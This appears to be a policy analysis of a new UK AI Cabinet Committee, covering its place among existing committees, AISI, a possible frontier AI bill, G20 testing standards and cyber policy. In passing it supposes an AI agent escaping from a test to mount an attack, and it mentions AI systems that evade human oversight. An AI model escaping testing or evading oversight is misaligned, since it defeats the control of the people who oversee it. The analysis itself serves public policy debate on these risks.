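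The next official list could show the committee's members and terms of reference. This need not take long. Starmer set up his Middle East committee in May 2026, and the list of 11 May included it with all six members.

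## How the AI Cabinet Committee fits with the bodies that already exist

The latest official list of Cabinet committees dates from 10 September 2026, less than three months before Burnham's announcement. In it the Cabinet Office named eight bodies:

| Body | Chair | Subject in its terms of reference |
|---|---|---|
| National Economic Council | Prime Minister | Good growth, living standards and the economy |
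| National Security Council | Prime Minister | Defence, national security, foreign policy and resilience |
| National Security Council (Nuclear) | Prime Minister | Nuclear deterrence and nuclear security |
| National Security Council (Resilience) | First Secretary of State | Overseeing the delivery of national resilience |
| Europe | Prime Minister | European affairs |
| Domestic Affairs | First Secretary of State | Domestic affairs, including the delivery of domestic policy |
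| Legislation | Leader of the House of Commons | Primary legislation |
| COBR | Usually the secretary of state most concerned, otherwise a Cabinet Office minister or the Prime Minister | The response to national emergencies |

Burnham had cut the number of Cabinet committees and sub-committees, not counting COBR, from twelve under Starmer in May 2026 to seven by September. He dropped the Digital and Technology committee, the only one whose remit mentioned technology, so the AI Cabinet Committee partly fills a gap he created. Perhaps he believed over the summer that the AI Taskforce and a minister attending Cabinet would be enough.

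### AI in the September list

None of the eight terms of reference mentions AI. Ministers could still discuss it, since almost any AI question falls under domestic affairs, national security or the economy. The more practical difficulty was who would attend.

Narayan is not a named member of any of the eight bodies. His rank can't be the reason, because two other ministers of state have permanent seats. The Security Minister sits on two committees, and the minister for relations with Europe and the devolved governments sits on three.

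The three departments that divided up DSIT's work are unevenly represented on cabinet committees. Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, sits on six of the seven committees that have fixed members, as does John Healey, the Chancellor. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, and Lisa Nandy, the culture secretary, have one seat each, both on the Resilience committee. Reynolds is not a named member of the National Economic Council, which consists of Burnham, Haigh and Healey.

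Committees can invite other ministers "according to the agenda", so Narayan and Reynolds may have attended often. But unlike permanent members, invited ministers rely on somebody noticing that an item concerns them.

The September list is also a better guide to Burnham's habits than Starmer's lists are. The four committees Burnham chairs have between three and eight members, and only the Europe committee has a deputy chair, the foreign secretary. If he follows this pattern, the AI Cabinet Committee will be fairly small and may have no deputy chair.

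### What a new committee can add, and what it can duplicate

For example, in September it was not obvious which body should handle the issue of cheap Chinese AI models. Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, and the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee expects low cost and easy access to speed up the models' use around the world. It warned that models developed abroad could become widely embedded in the British economy.

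Reynolds might welcome these models, because small firms can afford them. The home secretary might worry about depending on them, and Haigh would need a rule for public bodies. Only the Resilience committee had all three as named members, and it oversees delivery rather than setting policy.

The AI Cabinet Committee would give departments a regular forum for settling disputes like this. It would also bring the disputes before Burnham, and a department that might resist another for months has less reason to do so once the Prime Minister has ruled.

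This only works if ministers have the real argument in the committee. Former ministers told the Institute for Government that this often didn't happen in Cabinet committees. Ed Vaizey, a former Conservative minister for the digital economy, called them "tick-boxy". David Hanson, a former Labour minister, recalled that "really the decisions were being made somewhere else". Burnham, Haigh and Healey already sit together on four committees. If they settle AI policy among themselves beforehand, the new committee will have little effect on decisions.

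The AI Cabinet Committee could also duplicate the work of existing committees. A plan to attract data centres could go to the National Economic Council, one for AI in hospitals to Domestic Affairs, and one for AI-enabled cyberattacks to the National Security Council or its Resilience committee. Each of these plans could now go to the new committee too. Departments might then choose the committee most likely to agree with them, or the same ministers might discuss the same paper twice.

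Terms of reference could prevent much of this. One workable rule would be to send the AI Cabinet Committee questions about AI itself, such as what developers must disclose, and leave policies that merely use AI to the other committees. Some cases would still be borderline, but the Cabinet Secretariat already decides which committee should take a paper when several could.

It is less clear which body is responsible for everyday uses of AI. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that Britain has many regulators dealing with some of the harms of AI but "no single body" to coordinate them. The committee's MPs and peers had heard about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public places without consent.

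The AI Cabinet Committee could not coordinate the regulators directly, because it has authority only over ministers. It could bring together the ministers responsible for prisons, policing and employment, which would be new, since the justice secretary is not a named member of any committee in the September list. But Burnham announced the committee alongside warnings about frontier AI, and a system for profiling prisoners may be quite simple software. If he limits the remit to frontier AI, individual departments will remain responsible for harms from simpler systems.

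### The jobs that stay with other bodies

A Cabinet committee makes decisions but has no programme staff or laboratory, so most of the government's work on AI will stay with the bodies that already do it.

The AI Taskforce will still help public bodies adopt AI. The AI Cabinet Committee might decide, for instance, whether jobcentres may use AI to assess claims. If it approved, the AI Taskforce would help the DWP introduce the technology. The boundary is less clear for strategy, because in July the UK government made the AI Taskforce responsible for both directing and implementing it. A committee of ministers chaired by Burnham would naturally take over the direction, leaving the AI Taskforce to propose strategy and implement it.

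AISI will still test frontier models and advise ministers, and Haigh's department would normally bring AISI's findings to the rest of the government. AISI's directors can also write to the Prime Minister directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in November in a letter that made the news. A committee that met regularly would give them a more routine way to reach him.

DBIST keeps the science budget, the Sovereign AI Unit and the screening of foreign takeovers. The AI Cabinet Committee might agree how much Britain should rely on foreign AI companies, but Reynolds's officials would still choose which British companies to back. Online safety stays with Nandy's department.

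The NCSC, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, will keep advising organisations about attacks and collecting reports of them. It supplies much of the evidence on AI-assisted hacking, while AISI's evidence comes from testing models, so ministers will need both.

The National Security Council will presumably keep responsibility for defence, intelligence and hostile states' use of AI. Much of that material is secret, which is a practical reason not to move it to a new committee that might include the health or education secretary. But a British company may want to sell hospitals the same model that helps a hostile state write malicious software, so the two committees will sometimes have to consider the same subject.

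The three cases below show how the division might work. The government has not published terms of reference for the AI Cabinet Committee, so these cases are inferences from the September terms of reference and the usual rules for collective agreement.

### An AI-enabled attack on a department

The department under attack would lead the response, with technical help from the NCSC. This is roughly what happened at the DWP in November, when the department took its own services offline and Burnham told the House of Commons Liaison Committee that the Work and Pensions Secretary would give the Commons more detail that afternoon.

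If the disruption were bad enough to be a national emergency, ministers would meet in COBR, whose terms of reference include "the restoration of disrupted services". An attack that stopped benefit payments would surely qualify. The November attack did not stop payments, so it is a less obvious case, and the Prime Minister's Office did not mention COBR in its account of the response.

In May, COBR's entry in the official list allowed officials, local government and outside representatives to be invited. The September entry mentions only ministers. The Cabinet Office probably shortened the text without changing the practice, since ministers dealing with a hacked network would need people there who understood it.

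Once services were back, the Resilience committee, which Haigh chairs, would be the natural place to check whether departments had fixed the weaknesses that Burnham's reviews find, because the committee oversees delivery. Oddly, the Work and Pensions Secretary, who runs the highest-spending department, is not one of its 11 named members and would have to be invited.

The AI Cabinet Committee would change very little in the first few days, and might get in the way if officials had to brief two groups of ministers. It would become useful if investigators traced the attack to a particular company's model, or to an agent that had escaped from a test. Ministers would then have to decide what to require of the developer, which has little to do with restoring services or making departments more resilient. The AI Cabinet Committee would handle that decision while the Resilience committee handled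 defences.

General cyber policy will probably stay outside the AI Cabinet Committee. The government plans to publish a National Cyber Action Plan on 9 December, nine days after Burnham's announcement, so ministers have almost certainly agreed most of the plan without the committee.

### A proposal for an AI bill

Narayan would lead on a bill to regulate frontier AI, with Haigh as the senior minister, because the Cabinet Office is responsible for AI strategy. Going by the September terms of reference, he would seek Domestic Affairs' agreement to the policy. This committee has only four named members: Haigh, Healey, the home secretary, and the minister for relations with Europe and the devolved governments.

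That would be awkward. Haigh chairs Domestic Affairs, so she would be judging a proposal from her own department, and in a write-round Narayan would be writing to his own boss. Reynolds might well have the strongest objections, because his department wants AI companies to invest in Britain, yet he would not be a permanent member. He could reply to the letter or attend by invitation, but his part in the decision would be less secure than Haigh's.

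The AI Cabinet Committee would probably take over this step from Domestic Affairs. Narayan would write to Burnham, whose support he would need anyway, and Reynolds could argue his case at the meeting if Burnham made him a member. But a write-round can't finish until the chair replies, and Burnham has less time than Haigh, so minor questions about the bill could be delayed at No 10.

Ministers would have to settle many questions before legislation could be drafted. If they wanted a power to halt a model's release, as the BIST Committee recommended in November, for example, they would have to decide who would exercise it. AISI has the expertise, but companies that now let it test their models voluntarily might become more guarded if it could also stop a launch. A new regulator would avoid this problem, but it would cost money and compete with AISI for the same few specialists.

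That choice concerns Haigh, who is responsible for AISI; Reynolds, who deals with the companies; and Healey, who would have to pay. A committee that includes all three would be most useful for questions like this.

The bill would then go to the Legislation committee, which would keep its role. Its 11 members include the chief whips from both Houses and the secretaries of state for Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but not Burnham, Haigh or Healey. It could in theory refuse parliamentary time to a bill that the Prime Minister's committee had approved, but a bill with Burnham's public backing would have a good chance of getting a slot. This may be the most important benefit the bill would get from his chairmanship.

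### A British position on international testing standards

AISI would lead on the technical content and is due to publish details of new standards before the G20 meets in Miami. Haigh would be accountable for AISI's work, and the foreign secretary would probably lead the negotiations with other governments.

Under the September terms of reference, the British position would go to the National Security Council, which covers foreign policy and includes both Haigh and the foreign secretary. Reynolds is not a named member, although his department is responsible for trade. He would have an interest because the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thinks Britain could become a world leader in exporting AI assurance, which means checking that AI systems are safe and work properly. The wording of an international standard could decide which firms are allowed to do that checking. If the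 standards differed from the European Union's rules on AI, the Europe committee would also have a claim to the issue.

The AI Cabinet Committee could make more difference here than in the other two cases, because a testing standard is only partly foreign policy. Ministers have to agree which models should be tested, who may test them, and what happens to a model that fails. They also have to decide whether Britain will require at home what it asks of other countries. If the same ministers settled both the standards and the policy for an AI bill, Britain would be less likely to urge others to adopt rules it doesn't have itself.

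The AI Cabinet Committee may not meet in time to approve AISI's first version, so Burnham might clear it himself or leave AISI to publish it as technical advice. This may not matter much, because AISI is publishing the details for discussion. In the exchange that Byrne published, Burnham described his four principles as the start of a conversation about "global guardrails", a term he attributed partly to President Trump, and said they would help everyone to talk "the same language". The committee could settle a firmer British position during 2027.

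Even then, the National Security Council would probably continue to decide how hard to press the United States and China. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, predicted in Burnham's first week that his challenge would be to balance domestic priorities with "a sharpening geopolitical environment". Strict tests might reassure British voters but annoy the American government, because American companies would have to pass them. The AI Cabinet Committee could work out which tests were worth having, but the National Security Council would be better placed to judge how they might harm Britain's other interests.

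### Opportunity and safety in one committee

Burnham gave one committee two aims, to unlock the opportunities of AI and to manage it safely. He could have divided them between the National Economic Council and the National Security Council.

Research on how Whitehall works offers some support for keeping them together. The Institute for Government commission that proposed an office like the OPMC in 2024 also recommended an executive Cabinet committee with a small number of key ministers. The commission was not writing about AI, but similar reasoning applies. If one committee approved an AI system for hospitals and another restricted the model it ran on, Burnham would probably have to settle the conflict, and it would be quicker for ministers to argue it once, in front of him.

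The two aims, safety and growth, also overlap. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee cited estimates that AI could make the economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If the MPs are right that this depends on public trust, a safety rule that builds trust can add at least as much to the economy as it costs. A committee concerned only with safety or only with growth might miss this.

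The worry is that ministers will put growth first whenever the aims conflict. The Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded in September that the government's approach to AI had focused on its benefits for growth, although the committee acknowledged "important steps" to reduce some risks, especially to national security. The case for growth is also easier to put to ministers, because the Chancellor can point to billions of pounds a year, while nobody can give a comparable figure for an accident that a rule might prevent. AISI used the words "highly uncertain" in its own warning to Burnham.

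Ministers would reply that safety already comes first. In a September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) wrote that the "overriding priority" was the safety and security of the British people. But ministers have not yet had to show this publicly by, for example, turning down a large investment because of something AISI had found.

Safety concerns could be given too little weight before a paper reaches the AI Cabinet Committee. Haigh is responsible both for AISI, which looks for dangers in AI, and for the AI Taskforce, which wants public bodies to use more of it. If the two bodies disagreed about a model, officials could work out a compromise inside the Cabinet Office, and other ministers would see only the result. Two separate committees would not solve this, because both would depend on papers from the same department.

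The case for a single committee is therefore probably stronger, as long as Burnham includes the home secretary or the Security Minister as well as the ministers for business and public services. He would also need to ensure AISI's advice reaches them intact. The Treasury can already insist on how its objections are worded in a department's paper, and Burnham could give AISI the same right for any paper on frontier AI, without a new law. Ministers could still overrule AISI, but they would know its advice.

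## The first week: reactions and the decisions waiting

In the week after the announcement, people responded to Burnham's warning about AI, to the attack on the DWP and to his plans for the G20. Hardly anyone seems to have commented on the AI Cabinet Committee itself.

### Responses to the AI Cabinet Committee

The Associated Press and Reuters stories carried by ABC News and The Straits Times did not mention the committee. Self and Zhang reported it but quoted nobody's opinion of it. When Byrne published his exchange with Burnham that evening, he introduced it as about "new principles that will guide our approach to AI safety". Byrne had complained in October that the government could not decide how or when to act on AI, so a new body to make such decisions ought to interest him. But Burnham had not mentioned the committee when he set out the principles.

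The government had published one sentence about the committee, with no terms of reference and no member named except Burnham. That left very little to praise or attack, so the silence doesn't mean that people approved. A list of members would probably give them more to react to. People who worry about losing control of AI could object if the home secretary were left out, and technology companies could object if the business secretary were.

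The Prime Minister's Office gave no date for the committee's first meeting. Governments don't normally announce when Cabinet committees meet, so the committee could have met in the first week without anyone outside government knowing.

### Responses to the warning

Byrne welcomed the principles but asked whether the companies would go along with them. Burnham replied that some people in the industry wanted governments to intervene, which did not settle the question.

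On the day of the hearing, Anthropic's Dario Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend). As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable. The announcement's timing may be a coincidence, although Burnham had spoken to Amodei two days earlier.

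The 14-day wait targets the process that worried AISI, in which companies use their newest models to build the next ones. But neither delay is long. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project, whose Daniel Kokotajlo had given evidence to the BIST Committee, estimated that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. If they are right, one company can't slow the field much by holding back. This is a decent argument for government intervention, and may be part of what Burnham was hearing from the industry.

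After the warning, Narayan suggested on 2 December that people open a second bank account "to add a bit of resilience" against cyberattacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*). This would help someone whose bank went offline, but it would not have helped the claimants who couldn't update their benefit claims in November, because the fault lay with the department. Reuters noted that the Bank of England had flagged risks from frontier AI the week before, so Narayan may have had the banks in mind. Burnham had told MPs that he didn't want to alarm anyone, and advice like this makes alarm harder to avoid.

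The press reports from the day of the hearing quoted no opposition politicians. On 4 December PoliticsHome's *Where Are The Political Dividing Lines Being Drawn On AI?* (2026) treated the parties' positions as still taking shape. Pressure on the government over the autumn had come from several parties. Byrne is Labour, and the Liberal Democrats Lord Clement-Jones and Victoria Collins had both questioned ministers about AI. In September Lord Goldsmith, a Conservative peer, asked what the government was discussing with other countries about the dangers of superintelligent AI. Burnham also gave Rishi Sunak the credit for AISI, which made it awkward for the Conservatives to attack it.

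### What is due, and when

The government has several decisions to make and documents to publish, but it has not said that any of them will go to the AI Cabinet Committee.

| What is due | When | What the government has promised |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's details of new international standards | Before the G20 meets in Miami | A text for discussion |
| National Cyber Action Plan | 9 December 2026 | Better cyber defences for businesses and the public |
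| Amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | No date | A review of whether the new rules should cover government services |
| Manchester Compact | G20 leaders' summit, November 2027 | An attempt to reach international agreement |
| A law on frontier AI | No date | To legislate "wherever necessary" |

### Whether to legislate

The AI bill is the biggest of these decisions, and ministers have been vaguest about it. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reported two days after the hearing that the government would seek common safeguards through the G20 before introducing a dedicated British law. Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

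Ministers had described their policy in different ways since September. On 28 September Lord Wood of Anfield, answering Lord Goldsmith's question for the Foreign Office, said existing regulators would oversee most AI systems "at the point of use". Financial regulators, for example, would deal with a bank's AI, and the medicines regulator with AI in a medical device. Two weeks later Narayan said the government would legislate wherever necessary. The two statements are compatible, since "most" leaves room for exceptions, but they give a company little idea of what to expect.

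Regulating AI at the point of use works best when the harm happens there. An AI system that unfairly rejects a mortgage application has a user, a customer and a regulator. An AI model that helps build its successor inside a laboratory may have no customers yet, so it is unclear which existing regulator would be responsible. If ministers accept AISI's warning, frontier AI is the obvious candidate for an exception to point-of-use regulation.

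The calls for a law came partly from Burnham's own party. Dawn Butler, who chairs the group of Labour MPs from London, argued on 10 November that it was time for the law to catch up with AI (Butler, 2026, *Dawn Butler MP*). In September, *We must legislate to ensure the AI revolution delivers for us all* (2026), an opinion article in PoliticsHome, recalled that Burnham had won his seat, Makerfield, with the slogan "For Us", and asked how technology was working for us. A parliamentary committee also called for an AI bill that month. This was presumably the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which published its report on AI regulation in September.

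These people do not all want the same bill. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Such a bill could be short and would not regulate most British businesses. The BIST Committee's proposals would go further, with duties to report incidents, prove safety before release and prevent harm, and a power for the state to stop a model's deployment. The Joint Committee on Human Rights was concerned with uses such as facial recognition and software that flags workers for discipline, which have little to do with frontier AI. A bill designed to satisfy everyone would be long and would involve most departments.

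*UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), published on the website openDemocracy on 8 October, reported that ministers were divided over similar questions and that the government was struggling to agree how far the rules should go and which risks they should address. Putting the G20 first lets ministers postpone some of that argument, which may be part of the appeal.

There are better reasons to wait for the G20 before legislating. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese, and a company that disliked a British law could release its models in Britain later than elsewhere. If Parliament legislated in 2027 and the G20 then agreed something different, companies would face two sets of rules and Parliament might have to amend a law it had just passed. Burnham may also find it easier to persuade other leaders if he doesn't arrive with a finished British scheme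 for them to copy.

The main objection is the delay. If ministers waited until the leaders' summit in November 2027 to introduce a bill, it would probably not become law until 2028. At the rate of progress Narayan gave Parliament in September, the cyber tasks that frontier models can complete would be more than four times as long by the summit.

A G20 agreement would not remove the need for a law either. If the Manchester Compact asked developers to report incidents, Britain would still need an Act to make them do it.

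Some of the proposals don't depend much on other countries. Better protection for whistleblowers is a matter of British employment law, and it would cover people at Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London. Ministers could also draft a duty to report incidents now and adjust the details later. Waiting makes much more sense for a power to halt a model's release, because the American government would probably object if Britain used it alone against an American company.

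### The G20 and AISI's standards

In a September speech to the United Nations General Assembly, Burnham first promised to put AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency. The Danish newspaper report *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (B.T., 2026) says he told the assembly that Britain would work towards common global principles and standards, which would give governments the transparency and access they needed. By the end of November he had added the four principles, a name for the agreement and a role for AISI.

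Britain next takes over the presidency in Miami. According to the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Burnham told MPs that Britain could "start to convene people" once its presidency began. ABC News reported that he wants the group to sign the compact at the November 2027 summit, which Barker says he will host in Manchester.

AISI therefore has a few weeks at most to publish details of the new standards. It is unlikely to finish the standards in that time, and the Prime Minister's Office promised only details "for discussion". A usable standard would have to specify which models developers must test and for what, how much access the testers get, and who sees the results. It would also have to make results comparable across countries, so that a model that fails in London doesn't pass in Tokyo because the testers there gave it easier tasks.

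AISI has some advantages here. Britain chairs the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the European Union and France, as Lord Wood told Lord Goldsmith. AISI is also well funded for such a body. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. But Lord Wood did not name China among the members, and Chinese developers may not like a standard they had no part in writing.

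In *How the UK should push for safer AI*, written for the foreign policy think tank Chatham House, Krasodomski (2026) argued that Britain could use its presidency to lead on guardrails against losing control of AI. But it needed the United States and China on board, which he saw as the central difficulty. So far, Burnham has presented his principles only as a way to start the conversation.

The American position is unclear. In September Donald Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president. But after meeting Xi Jinping in November, he said the two had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). In its account of the meeting, China said AI should stay "always under human control", which is very close to what Burnham wants the G20 to say.

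So the G20 may agree fairly easily on a sentence about human control. Independent verification will be much harder, because it means letting outsiders examine models that both governments regard as strategic assets. Without those checks, Burnham would still have a compact to sign in Manchester, but it would provide no way to tell whether the developers were keeping to it.

Barker doubted the timetable for a different reason, writing that it "could shift dramatically" if Burnham's first four months in office were any guide. Burnham seems to share the worry. He called the speed at which AI had risen up the agenda since July "unbelievable" and acknowledged that the world could not wait for the November summit to act, according to The Straits Times. He could use the G20's ministerial meetings in 2027 to agree the easier parts earlier, such as a common format for reporting incidents.

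### The cyber bill, the action plan and the Budget money

The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill will tighten security rules for services such as health, energy and water. After the attack on the DWP, the obvious criticism of the bill was that it did not cover government departments. The government responded with an amendment that commits it to review whether the bill should cover them.

An amendment like that changes nothing immediately, because Parliament has to pass the bill, somebody has to carry out the review, and ministers then have to decide whether to accept its findings. In the meantime, the bill would require a water company to report a serious attack within 24 hours but would not require the same of the department that pays the state pension.

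There is a case for a review, because the bill relies partly on fines. Fining a department mostly moves public money from one part of government to another, and could leave the department with less to spend on its own defences. The bill's duty to report attacks doesn't have this problem, so ministers could probably have extended it to departments straight away.

The bill might also be a quicker way to introduce some rules on AI. In October ministers said they would consider using it to protect essential services against AI systems that evade human oversight. But amendments have to fit a bill's subject, which in this case is the security of services and their suppliers. The bill could perhaps require a hospital to control the AI agents it uses, but it could hardly set up a regime for testing frontier models before release.

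The National Cyber Action Plan is due on 9 December, and the Prime Minister's Office has called it a "generational upgrade" to the country's defences. That is less than two weeks after the DWP detected the attack, and the reviews Burnham ordered are unlikely to have finished by then. The plan may therefore need revising fairly soon, especially on old government systems.

The Budget's £500 million is for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences, and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils. The Prime Minister's Office did not say how many years the money has to last or how much each purpose will get.

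How the new money is split matters a lot for AISI. If its American counterpart's $10 million is an eighth of AISI's budget, AISI spends about $80 million a year, and even a fifth of the new money would exceed that. But schools, hospitals and councils run many thousands of computer systems and could use up the whole sum. The £23 million that the Chancellor gave the AI Economics Institute fits none of the three purposes, so it is presumably separate.

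Departments and AISI, not the AI Cabinet Committee, will spend the £500 million. Cabinet committees don't normally hold money.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

On 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed a problem that no single department could deal with. Each had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, according to their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). Cryptography keeps messages and payments secret, and lets a computer check that it is really connected to a bank or a government website. Both companies found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models.

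They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer American "post-quantum" standards, which are designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies will finish moving to those standards in the first half of 2027, earlier than they had planned.

The Record reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026) that Britain's cyber agency, after a briefing from the United States, considered the discovery new and valid. The agency said the discovery concerned algorithms now in use, but it saw no immediate threat.

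The NCSC can advise organisations on what to replace, but it doesn't run their systems or pay for the work. Haigh would have to consider government websites, the Treasury banks and payments, Reynolds businesses, Nandy telecoms, and the defence secretary military communications. The health secretary might worry about patient records, because an attacker can copy encrypted files today and read them once there is a way to decrypt them. Ministers would have to decide whether to set a deadline for private companies and which systems to change first, since the same few specialists would be in demand everywhere.

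The National Security Council and its Resilience committee could take those decisions, and may be better suited to the secret parts. In this episode, Anthropic and OpenAI told the American government first, and the Americans briefed Britain's agency. Burnham's second principle is that developers should tell governments about the risks they find, so ministers will also have to decide whether hearing about them through an ally is enough.
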